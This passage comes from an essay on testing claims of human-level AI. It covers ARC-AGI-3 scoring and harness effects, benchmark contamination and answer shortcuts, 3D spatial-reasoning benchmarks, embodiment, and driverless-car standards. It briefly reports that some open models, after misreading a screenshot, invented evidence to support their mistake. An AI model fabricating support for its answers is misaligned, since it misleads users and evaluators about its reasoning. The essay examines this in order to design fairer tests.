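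Majumdar would replace the phrase with AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ specifies how often each task comes up, Π is the scoring rule, and B is the budget of computing, memory, time, practice and tools. A claim of AGI that leaves out any of these is undefined, so it is neither true nor false.

Naming a population and a set of tasks answers much of this objection. "Matches the median licensed driver on these 200 routes" has a definite reference point, unlike "matches a human". The tester must also state how often each kind of task comes up and what resources the machine may use, but this can be done. The point about human limitations matters less, because a test that compares machines with people does not assume that matching people means being able to solve everything.

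Naming a population cannot make the result hold for other tasks. Majumdar proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's claim to AGI. For example, a car might complete every trip in dry weather and none in snow. If the pass mark is 95 per cent, the car passes with 96 per cent when 4 per cent of the trips are snowy, but fails with 94 per cent when 6 per cent are. The verdict changes although the car has not, mostly because the pass mark applies to an average that hides the car's total failure in snow. The tester should therefore report results for snow separately and say which conditions the verdict covers. People do not usually conclude that driving ability is undefined because a driver who learned in Florida struggles in a Minnesota winter.

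Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can certify AGI whenever it is present and never when it is absent, which rules out a perfect test. Driving examiners also lack a perfect test, so they sample a driver's behaviour and accept that they will sometimes be wrong.

### Tools, time, practice and help

Many testing disputes begin with the budget, Majumdar's B. Tools can change what a task measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a question about historical events, which tests searching rather than memory if the system can look up the answer online. They say that, at a minimum, people in the baseline study should have whatever tools the machine has.

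Time is harder to equalise. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares, and the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the benchmark, reports that people had about 20 minutes per game, with a hard limit of 30. Machines are limited by moves instead, and the tester stops a machine after it has used five times the human median for a level. The score therefore measures how few moves the machine makes and ignores how long it thinks between them. This is reasonable for a game that waits for the player, but a test of driving in traffic also has to measure time.

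The budget also includes money. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 running GPT-6 Astra on the 55 games in one private set, or roughly $475 a game. Human participants cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Giving people and models equal practice is probably impossible, because adults have handled objects for decades and a model has been trained on more text than anyone could read. The foundation therefore makes the games new to everybody and gives each person one attempt at each. Developers can still train a model on thousands of similar games, and the foundation tries to discount scores obtained this way.

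Human help can enter through the harness, the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory and instructions. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another it scored zero with or without the harness. The harness evidently contained human ideas that suited some games and not others. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying moves that people had made. When a driverless car phones a human operator at difficult junctions, it is similarly unclear whether the test measures the machine or the person.

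### What 100 per cent means on ARC-AGI-3

The foundation includes a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed it independently. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who finished that level. If the baseline is *h* moves and the machine takes *a*, the machine's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games.

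The baseline was originally the second-best player. ARC Prize changed it to the median because an early lucky choice could decide who did best on a level, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. This change and a more generous cap raised scores by about half a percentage point.

The foundation often states that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, which is easy to misunderstand. In its records for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42 per cent. In one game, only two of 14 players finished. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent. A similar "100 per cent" for the earlier ARC-AGI-2 meant that at least two people had solved some part of each task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports no known case of one person getting everything right on the set used to score machines.

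In *momom2's shortform*, on the same forum, the critic momom2 calls the scoring "basically p-hacking" because the baseline counts only people who succeeded and the formula lowers the score for anything below it. That accusation is too strong, since the foundation publishes its rule and the number of moves needed to finish a level can come only from people who finished it. But momom2 is right that the resulting "human" is better than the average participant. The baseline is a version of the median skilled adult, where "skilled" means having completed the level.

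### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's engineers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When the engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as much output, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, as reported in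 The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

When Astra appeared in September, the foundation tested it on private games in two setups and published both results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. It scored 99.9 per cent with a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

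These headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 with the standard harness and 98.6 with the adapter. Two settings lower, it scored 54.8 and 99.9. Across the lower settings, its score fell as low as 17.5 with the standard harness but never below 96.7 with the adapter.

The 62.7 figure measures how well Astra plays through the interface used for every company's model, where it has to decide what will matter later and write it down. This figure is better for comparing models, though it also reflects skill at taking notes. The 99.9 figure measures how well Astra plays with memory features that OpenAI designed for it and that customers can use. It is better for comparing Astra with people, because the human participants could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. With the adapter and the maximum setting,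 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

Neither score measures the model alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role in its title, because a similar harness took Sol only to 38.3 on the public games. The harness let Astra use an ability that Sol largely lacked. Comparing Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 7.8 would also be misleading, since it credits the new model with the effect of the new harness. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7 with Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

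The harness can even change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the adapter but 70.3 per cent with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 per cent with the adapter and 49.8 per cent with the standard harness.

ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra built one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of a model and its tools, since the human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

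Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the components work and the components may not be separable. They accept the awkward consequence that a better harness makes the same model count as more intelligent, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. Whole-system testing is right for the three-part test, provided the developer submits one harness, fixes it in advance and uses it for all three parts. Otherwise a company could use a separate program for each part.

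### Keeping the test honest

Test makers usually protect against contamination by keeping the questions secret. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for demonstration and two private sets of 55 games each. Companies' models play the "semi-private" set through outside servers, so the foundation requires the companies to retain no data and admits that some leakage is possible. The foundation uses the other set for its own competition and gives very few partners access to it.

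Keeping test tasks secret protects a benchmark less well than it used to. ARC-AGI-2 represents colours as numbers, and its private tasks resemble its public ones. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 in its reasoning. The instructions had included neither the codes nor the benchmark's name, so the model had very probably trained on ARC material.

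A developer can prepare a model for the private tasks without stealing them. The developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. The private tasks will then differ little from ones the model has practised, so they have to differ in kind from the public examples. The foundation considers two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. A tester of 3D reasoning could apply the same idea to rooms and objects, so that the private scenes are not just old ones with the furniture moved.

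Another check is to compare scores on public and private items. ARC Prize expects a stable difference between them and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the private set has leaked. This check requires knowing which set is harder, and the foundation's documents disagree. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Human scores on both sets would show which is harder, and a tester should collect them before any machine takes the test.

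Even good tasks become less useful as tests when AI systems improve. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams scored 24 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in 2025. A year later the best score was 91.25 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation now plans a new version roughly every year, although this makes scores from different years harder to compare.

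### How many successes are enough

Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give wildly different results when it repeats a task, particularly one with several steps. If a machine succeeds in 95 per cent of trials and the trials are independent, its chance of ten successes in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, it needs to succeed in about 99 per cent of trials.

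Weak machines can also pass short tests by chance. A machine that succeeds only 75 per cent of the time still has about a 6 per cent chance of a perfect run of ten. A tester who wants to be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is at least 95 per cent needs 59 successes without a failure. For a success rate of at least 99 per cent, the same confidence requires 299.

These figures assume that failures occur at random, but often they don't. A machine might always succeed in 95 per cent of rooms and always fail in the other 5 per cent. If the tester picks one room at random and repeats it ten times, the machine has a 95 per cent chance of a perfect run. With ten rooms chosen at random, the chance falls to 60 per cent. A test therefore needs both repeats of the same task, to measure how erratic the machine is, and new tasks, to measure how much it can handle.

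ARC Prize publishes the result of a single run, which is understandable at these prices but makes some results hard to interpret. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with its reasoning setting at "none" and 17.5 per cent at "low". More reasoning may have made it worse, or one of the runs may have been unlucky.

Retries create the opposite problem. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues first ran one Claude model on the public games. They then reran every game with a score below 80 using a stronger Claude model and kept the higher result. They disclosed this rule, but the 99 per cent score combines results from two models and includes second attempts. A machine that solves each game half the time would, on average, solve 75 per cent of them if it could retry each failure once.

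People make mistakes too, so the human sample should face the same number of trials and the same rule about retries as the model. But people remember the task and improve, unlike a model whose memory is cleared before each trial. The tester can deal with this by giving both the people and the model a new variant each time, after testing on other people that the variants are equally difficult.

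## Testing 3D reasoning

3D reasoning means working out shapes, positions, viewpoints and movements in three-dimensional space. It takes several skills: mentally rotating an object, picturing a scene from another viewpoint, folding or assembling shapes, remembering a layout, finding a route, and predicting how things will move. Someone can be good at finding routes but bad at assembling shapes, so a test needs tasks for each skill that are hard to do without that skill.

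### What psychologists measure in people

In the best-known human experiment, from 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight adults pairs of drawings of angular objects, each built from ten cubes. In half of the pairs, both drawings showed the same object at different angles. In the other half, one object was the mirror image of the other, so no rotation would make them match. The adults had to decide as fast as they could whether the two objects were the same.

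Response time increased almost linearly with the difference between the two angles. For matching pairs, it was roughly 1 + θ/60 seconds, where θ is the difference in degrees, so people took about one second with no rotation and four seconds for half a turn. Rotation in depth took no longer than rotation flat on the page. People seemed to be turning a solid object in their minds at a steady speed.

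These times are more informative than the number of right answers because they are evidence of how people reached them. In 1978 Steven Vandenberg and Allan Kuse turned the task into a paper test, which researchers have since used in hundreds of studies. People who take it don't rely on mental images alone, so a high score doesn't prove mental rotation, even in a human. In other standard tests, people work out where the holes punched in a folded sheet of paper will be when it is unfolded, or what shape a cut through a solid will leave.

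Response times mean much less for a machine, since they depend on the hardware and on how much text the model writes before it answers. A machine could also compare two objects by their coordinates instead of rotating them. But testers can still use the mirror images. Two mirror-image objects have the same parts with the same lengths, so a model that only checks for matching features will label them identical.

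### Questions about rooms on video

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a widely used test for machines. It has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces, including homes, offices and factories. The videos came from collections in which other researchers had already scanned the rooms in 3D and labelled the objects, so a program could fill in question templates and calculate most of the answers. Only the route-planning questions needed human writers. The other seven tasks are counting objects, comparing distances, giving directions, estimating object size, estimating room size, estimating the distance between two objects, and recalling the order in which objects appeared.

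Some questions are multiple choice. For the others, the model gives a number and gets partial credit for being close. If the true value is *y* and the guess is *ŷ*, the relative error is |*ŷ* − *y*|/*y*. There are ten error limits, from 50 per cent down to 5 per cent in steps of five, and the score is the share of limits that the error is below. Suppose a sofa is 4 metres from a door. A guess of 4.5 metres has an error of 12.5 per cent and scores 80 per cent, a guess of 5.5 metres scores 30 per cent, and a guess of 6 metres scores zero.

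People averaged 79 per cent on a sample of 400 questions, 33 points more than the best model of the time, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the gap varied widely by task. *Chain of Spatial Thoughts* (2026) reports that people scored 94 per cent or more on counting, directions, routes and the other tasks about layout, but only 46 to 60 per cent on the three kinds of measurement. Gemini scored 36 per cent on routes, compared with 96 for people, but slightly beat them on the sizes of objects, by 64 to 60. A model could therefore match people's average by becoming very good at estimating sizes while still being unable to work out a route.

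By 2026 some small models with special training seemed to have nearly caught up. The one in *SpatialSpeak* (2026) scored 73.0 and the one in *DK-VLM* (2026) scored 74.3, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored only 54.5.

*ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of the benchmark, gives good reasons to distrust those scores. Its team checked VSI-Bench's answers by hand and found wrong counts, impossible door heights, and room sizes distorted by the scanner. Many models also receive only 16 to 64 frames of each video, and the object in the question sometimes appears in none of them. The team relabelled 381 scenes and rewrote the questions to match the frames a model receives. On this version, the *DK-VLM* model's score fell by 16 points to 58.3. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 60.9 according to *S-Agent* (2026), but the comparison is rough because the two models received different numbers of frames.

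*ReVSI* also removed every frame that showed a certain kind of object and then asked the models how many of those objects there were. The correct answer was zero, but models with special spatial training often reported some.

### One question worked in full

In an invented example of VSI-Bench's direction questions, a video shows a living room and the question is: "If I stand at the door and face the sofa, is the lamp to my front-left, front-right, back-left, or back-right?"

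To answer it from the geometry, a model first has to work out a floor plan. Suppose that the door is at (1, 1), the sofa at (4, 2) and the lamp at (2, 4), in metres. From the door, the direction of the sofa is *f* = (4 − 1, 2 − 1) = (3, 1), and the direction of the lamp is *q* = (2 − 1, 4 − 1) = (1, 3). Two short sums then give the answer:

- *f*₁*q*₁ + *f*₂*q*₂ = 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. This is positive, so the lamp is ahead.
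- *f*₁*q*₂ − *f*₂*q*₁ = 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8. This is positive, so the lamp is on the left.

Now suppose the person filming the room stood at the sofa and pointed the camera at the door. The lamp would be on the right of the picture, and a model that just repeated the lamp's position in the picture would answer "ahead to the right". Yang and colleagues describe Gemini making this kind of mistake. It followed the camera's turn instead of working out which way someone coming through the door would turn.

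The model could also answer correctly without any of this. If the camera was ever in the doorway and pointing at the sofa, a single frame contains the answer. The model may also know where people usually put lamps, or have learned patterns in how the program generated the questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a text-only model on some of VSI-Bench's questions and tested it on the rest, without showing it any video. Its score rose from 24.7 to 42.7.

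Counting questions are even easier to exploit. More than half of the answers are "2", and a model that always answers "2" scores 62 per cent, partly because the scoring rule gives 40 per cent credit for that answer when the correct one is "3". A model can answer questions about the height of a refrigerator just by remembering how tall refrigerators usually are.

Special training seems to teach models a lot about guessing answers without the video. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions from the same templates as the benchmark, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. They then removed the most guessable questions, which made up 54 per cent of the benchmark. The trained model's score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7.

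A tester should therefore also run every question without the video. It would also be useful to flip the video left to right, so that the lamp is now ahead to the right but the question and the furniture are the same. A model would get credit only if it answered both versions correctly. Random guessing among four options would succeed one time in 16, and a model that relied on the wording would fail because it would give the same answer twice.

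### Scores in late 2026

Newer benchmarks are designed to prevent these shortcuts, and several have results for GPT-6 Astra. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) has 125 browser puzzles that people and models solve by clicking and dragging. In one, the player must get a sofa round a corridor corner and can see after each move whether it has stuck. A program generates new versions of every puzzle, and random clicking almost never succeeds. People solved 94.1 per cent, taking 33 seconds on average. Astra solved 74.1 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 65.3 and Gemini 4 Argon with 57.9.

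Astra came closest to people on puzzles that require mentally rotating, folding or cutting shapes, which are modern relatives of Shepard and Metzler's task. It scored 85.3 per cent on these, compared with 92.0 per cent for people. This looks like fast progress, although the earlier result comes from a different set of tasks. In March, *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 scored 50 per cent on an older visualisation task on which people score about 79 per cent. Astra did much worse when it had to follow moving objects and people over several frames. It was also less consistent than people, solving all three versions of a puzzle 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with their 84.8 per cent.

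*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests prediction. The model sees a picture, reads that someone will move an object a certain distance, and answers a question about the result, such as whether the object will then hide the cup. On photographs of real tabletops, Astra scored 89.9 per cent and people scored 77.2. In simulated homes, Astra scored 60.2 and people scored 64.2. Astra's lead on the photographs is probably real, because the gap is wider and the human score comes from 403 answers. The result in simulated homes is close to a tie, because the human score there comes from only 120 answers and could easily be eight points too high or too low.

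The largest recent gaps between people and AI models are on questions about what a scene implies. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes 522 open-ended questions about images and videos. One shows a row of law books and asks whether two more would fit on the shelf. There is enough space between the books for two more, but Astra's answer was no on all three attempts. It also gave the wrong wind direction when asked to infer it from a flag. On the spatial questions, people scored 94.9 per cent and Astra scored 53.6 per cent.

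The table gives the score of the best general-purpose model for each skill.

| Skill | People (%) | Best model (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating, folding and cutting shapes in the mind | 92.0 | GPT-6 Astra, 85.3 | Ding and colleagues |
| Reading positions, and what others can see | 97.3 | GPT-6 Astra, 72.0 | Ding and colleagues |
| Planning several moves ahead | 93.3 | GPT-6 Astra, 76.0 | Ding and colleagues |
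| Following movement over time | 94.7 | Claude Opus 5.5, 54.7 | Ding and colleagues |
| Predicting the result of a move, real photographs | 77.2 | GPT-6 Astra, 89.9 | Liu and colleagues |
| Predicting the result of a move, simulated homes | 64.2 | GPT-6 Astra, 60.2 | Liu and colleagues |
| Judging what fits and what is in reach | 94.9 | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6 | Elorian |

Understanding a whole place from a video may be even harder. People averaged 79.1 on *GST-Bench* (2026), while the best of 22 models, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 42.7. Models released since then may have narrowed the gap.

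*Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) reports that Astra answered 98 per cent of questions about height correctly but only 27 per cent of those about distance. Its overall score of 71.8 was slightly lower than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older model. A low score on distance is weak evidence of whether a machine matches people, because people also judge distance poorly, scoring 47 on VSI-Bench and about 41 on *GST-Bench*.

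### Humanity's First Exam

Most of these figures are averages, and a machine can have a high average while failing some easy task every few minutes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure such failures. Google DeepMind released the benchmark on 24 November. It has 544 elementary questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

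Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant correctly across repeated attempts, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score. Repetition alone explains some of the drop, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time if its errors are independent. The drop was often much larger among the weaker models. One model's rate of solving a family of questions at least once was 80 points higher than its rate of solving it consistently.

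Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Misjudging position, direction or path in an image caused 31 per cent of wrong answers, and miscounting caused 23 per cent. The benchmark is therefore only partly a test of 3D reasoning. Reading the colours of a neon sign, for example, requires good eyesight but no understanding of depth. The three-part test should copy the benchmark's scoring by families.

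The scores also need careful reading, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. A model that fails 10 per cent of the exam would therefore fail a far smaller share of easy questions in ordinary use. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected questions for *HumanSightBench* in a similar way, keeping only those that three people had all answered correctly and then dropping those that were already easy for models. Astra solved 65.6 per cent of the remaining 2,876 when it had three tries at each, and 27.5 per cent of the counting questions. Such a benchmark is good for finding faults, but it can't show how far a machine is from human level overall, because its makers chose questions that people pass and models fail.

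### Seeing or reasoning

Kelly and colleagues' figure of 73 per cent suggests that models fail mostly because of poor visual perception. Yang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro explain a sample of its wrong answers on VSI-Bench, reviewed the explanations by hand, and attributed about 71 per cent of the errors to faulty spatial reasoning.

Some of this disagreement comes from how the papers classify errors. If a model puts a cup on the wrong side of a plate, Kelly and colleagues call it a perception error because they include misjudged positions in that category, while Yang and colleagues count mistakes about direction and distance as reasoning errors. The models are also two years apart. In addition, an explanation a model writes after answering may not describe how it reached its answer.

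Changing one thing and measuring its effect on the score is more informative. Yang and colleagues did this by varying the map Gemini used to answer questions about which object is nearest. Gemini scored 46 per cent from the video alone, 56 per cent when it first drew its own map of the room on a 10 by 10 grid, 66 per cent when the researchers supplied a correct map, and 78 per cent when the correct map had a finer grid. The finer correct map removed more than half of the errors Gemini made from the video alone. The remaining errors presumably came from reasoning, or from the grid still being too coarse.

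For each photograph in *FlowBench*, Liu and colleagues also asked the same question about a picture taken after the move, so that the model could see the result instead of imagining it. Having to imagine the result lowered Astra's score by 3.1 points, Claude Fable 5.1's by 5.0 points, and that of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, by 13 points. Astra therefore lost more points on pictures that showed the result than it lost by having to imagine it, although some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key, which relies on estimated depths.

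A third kind of evidence comes from giving models more time to think, which should help if reasoning is their main problem. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning produced far smaller gains on visual questions than on text. Yang and colleagues found that prompting Gemini to think step by step lowered its average score, and *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect for open models across 13 benchmarks. Ding and colleagues may have found the reason, since most failures of the strongest models in *TuringSpace* began with a misread screenshot. The open models rarely corrected these early mistakes and instead invented evidence to support them.

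The strongest models of late 2026, then, seem to have more trouble seeing than reasoning about space. A tester could check this by giving each task twice, once as a picture and once as an exact list of coordinates. A model that passes only with the coordinates can reason about space but can't see it well enough. It should still fail the 3D part of the test, because people can do the tasks from pictures.

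### Whether spatial understanding needs a world model

Some researchers think that a machine needs a world model as well as better vision. A world model is a component that represents the state of the machine's surroundings and predicts how an action will change them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds this view and has argued for years that models trained to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence. Fei-Fei Li, one of the researchers behind VSI-Bench, co-founded a company, World Labs, to build models that generate and represent 3D worlds. Critics reply that a large enough general model will learn whatever it needs to know about space from pictures, video and text, without a separate component.

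The experiments with maps support LeCun and Li to some extent, since Gemini did better when it wrote down a layout before answering. In its maps, it placed neighbouring objects correctly relative to each other 64 per cent of the time, but its accuracy dropped sharply for objects further apart, as if it had made several small maps instead of one map of the whole space.

Calculating geometry explicitly helps models most with measurements. *SpaceMCP* (2026) let a small Gemini model use software that calculates positions and distances from the video. The model scored 71.8 on VSI-Bench overall and 88.3 on distances, where people score 47. It scored only 46.2 on counting, where a specially trained model scored 82.1. People would also score higher with a tape measure, so a tester who allows such software should either give people an equivalent tool or report the result separately.

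The results in *FlowBench* are less favourable to world models. Liu and colleagues had one model, PSI-0.6, generate a picture of the scene after the move and then answer from that picture. Its score in simulated homes fell from 73.1 to 50.7 because the generated pictures lost details that the questions depended on. Astra beat people on the real photographs without generating a picture first. But neither result refutes LeCun, who rejects predicting whole pictures and wants machines to predict in a more abstract form that leaves out irrelevant detail. Astra may also have learned something like a world model internally, but we can't tell from its answers alone.

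The test doesn't need to settle this dispute. As with Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, it only matters whether the machine can do the task. But the dispute suggests that the test should include arrangements nobody has filmed, such as a wardrobe lying on its side across a staircase. If LeCun is right, a machine without a world model should do badly on these and well on familiar rooms. Training on one type of scene does transfer imperfectly to another. After training on *FlowBench*'s simulated homes, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.3 per cent on them, above the human score, but 59.6 per cent on real photographs, well below it.

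### Tests in real rooms

In a real kitchen, drawers stick, wet mugs slip, and a robot can't undo a mistake by restarting. Robots have made coffee, but often in much easier conditions than those of the coffee test. In January 2024 the company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot putting a pod into a coffee machine and pressing the button, after training on about ten hours of recordings of people doing it. The machine was already in front of the robot. In 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh used GPT-4 to direct a robot arm that made coffee in more steps, from opening a drawer to pouring. This is closer to the coffee test, though the full test takes place in an unfamiliar house.

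Assembling furniture from a manual tests a different combination of skills, because it requires matching flat drawings to solid parts and then turning the parts to fit. In 2018, two robot arms at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore assembled the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, and planning the movements took more than half of that time. The robots' control was impressive, but the task left out most of the 3D reasoning because the engineers had programmed the order of the steps, so the robots never had to interpret the manual.

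Household benchmarks measure success rates over many tasks. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams controlled a simulated two-armed robot through 50 household chores, with 200 human demonstrations of each chore to learn from. The winning entry scored 26 per cent on a scale that gives partial credit for partly completed chores. In the same year, the company Physical Intelligence had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in real homes that were not in their training data. Results from the simulated contest are easier to repeat and compare, but the tests in real homes are better evidence that a robot can cope with a new place. Both results are more than a year old, a long time in this field, so a tester should not treat them as the limit of what robots can do.

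In the three-part test, a trial in real rooms needs the same conditions as the other parts: homes new to the machine, a time limit based on how long people take, and a count of all attempts. It also needs a rule about hidden help, because a person with a headset can steer a robot from another building, and a video of this looks just like one of a robot acting by itself.

### Whether the test must require a body

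The argument for requiring a body is strongest if AGI means what Mark Gubrud meant by it, a machine that can take a person's place in industrial work. A system that can explain how to fit a new tap but can't do it is not much use to someone who needs one fitted. Physical trials are also harder to fake. A system can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question with four options, but if it puts up a shelf and the shelf falls off the wall, it has clearly failed.

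Some researchers make the stronger claim that a machine can't *acquire* real spatial understanding without moving about and handling things. Recent experiments count against this, at least for the simpler skills. Ding and colleagues trained a small model on 55,000 solved puzzles from *TuringSpace*, all of them on a screen. Its success rate on new puzzles rose from 1.6 to 33.1 per cent. It also gained 9.9 points on VSI-Bench's videos of real rooms and improved at showing a robot where to point. The model remained far below human level, so the experiment doesn't show that training on a screen is enough to reach it.

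One argument against requiring a body is that paralysed people can still reason about space. Another is that if the tester marks down a machine's intelligence for a faulty gripper, a company with better hardware could pass with a worse model.

A tester could avoid most of this by having a person carry out the machine's instructions. A helper wearing a camera would stand in an unfamiliar kitchen and do exactly what the machine said, without correcting it or filling in missing steps, so a vague instruction like "Put it over there" would fail. People in the baseline group would direct a helper in the same way, over a video link. The machine would still have to find the coffee, judge whether the jug fits under the spout, and notice when its plan had gone wrong, but nobody would need to build a robot. The test would not measure some physical skills, such as knowing how hard to grip an egg. That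 seems an acceptable loss for a test of 3D *reasoning*, but passing would not show that a machine can do housework, which a tester would need a robot to assess.

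## Measuring whether a machine drives as well as a person

Testers know much more about how machines drive than about how they reason in 3D, because robotaxis already work in ordinary traffic and leave a record of miles and crashes. The best of these records comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In September 2026, Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the total at 14 cities, while *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas. The fleet estimates Herger takes from Bloomberg add up to more than 3,500 cars, about a third of them around San Francisco. The service is still growing quickly. In late October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the full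 expansion would take about a week.

These cars can drive, but whether they drive as well as a person depends on which roads they use and how the tester defines good driving.

### Levels of automation

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), published by SAE International, an engineering body that sets vehicle standards. It defines six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both while a person watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready, and if something breaks, the system must bring the car to a safe state, for instance by parking at the roadside. Level 5 is the same, but without Level 4's limits on where the car can go.

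A Level 4 car is limited to its operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and times in which it is designed to drive. This domain can be very small, as in one of SAE's examples, a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. That vehicle and a San Francisco robotaxi are both at Level 4. Level 5 covers every situation on the road that a human driver could manage, so a Level 5 car could still wait out a blizzard too severe for a human to drive in. No Level 5 car exists yet, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

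The levels describe the job a system is designed to do, not how well it does it, so a Level 4 car that crashed often would still be Level 4.

"Drives as well as a person" means different things at the two levels. A Level 4 car must drive at least as well as people do inside its domain. A Level 5 car must also be able to make the trips that a typical driver can make. A Level 4 car might be safer than almost anyone on the dry streets of Phoenix but unable to drive to a ski resort, which the median licensed driver can do.

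### Licence, crash rate or legal standard

A licensing exam is the simplest test. An examiner picks a route, watches for about half an hour and notes any faults. A person who can merge and give way on one set of streets can usually do so on others, but a machine may have practised the examiner's route thousands of times in simulation. The exam is also too short to show how dangerous a driver is. American drivers on city streets are involved in about four police-reported crashes per million miles. A driver a hundred times worse would still have more than a 99 per cent chance of finishing a 15-mile exam without a crash. The examiner would probably notice bad habits, but only the kinds that predict crashes by human drivers.

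A crash rate measures the harm directly, and outsiders can check it if the data are public. However, it compares the machine with an average that includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose nine drivers out of ten have 2 crashes per million miles and the tenth has 22. The average is 4, so a machine with a rate of 3 would be better than the average but worse than nine of the ten drivers. This matters if the standard is the median skilled adult, because the median driver in this example has a rate of 2.

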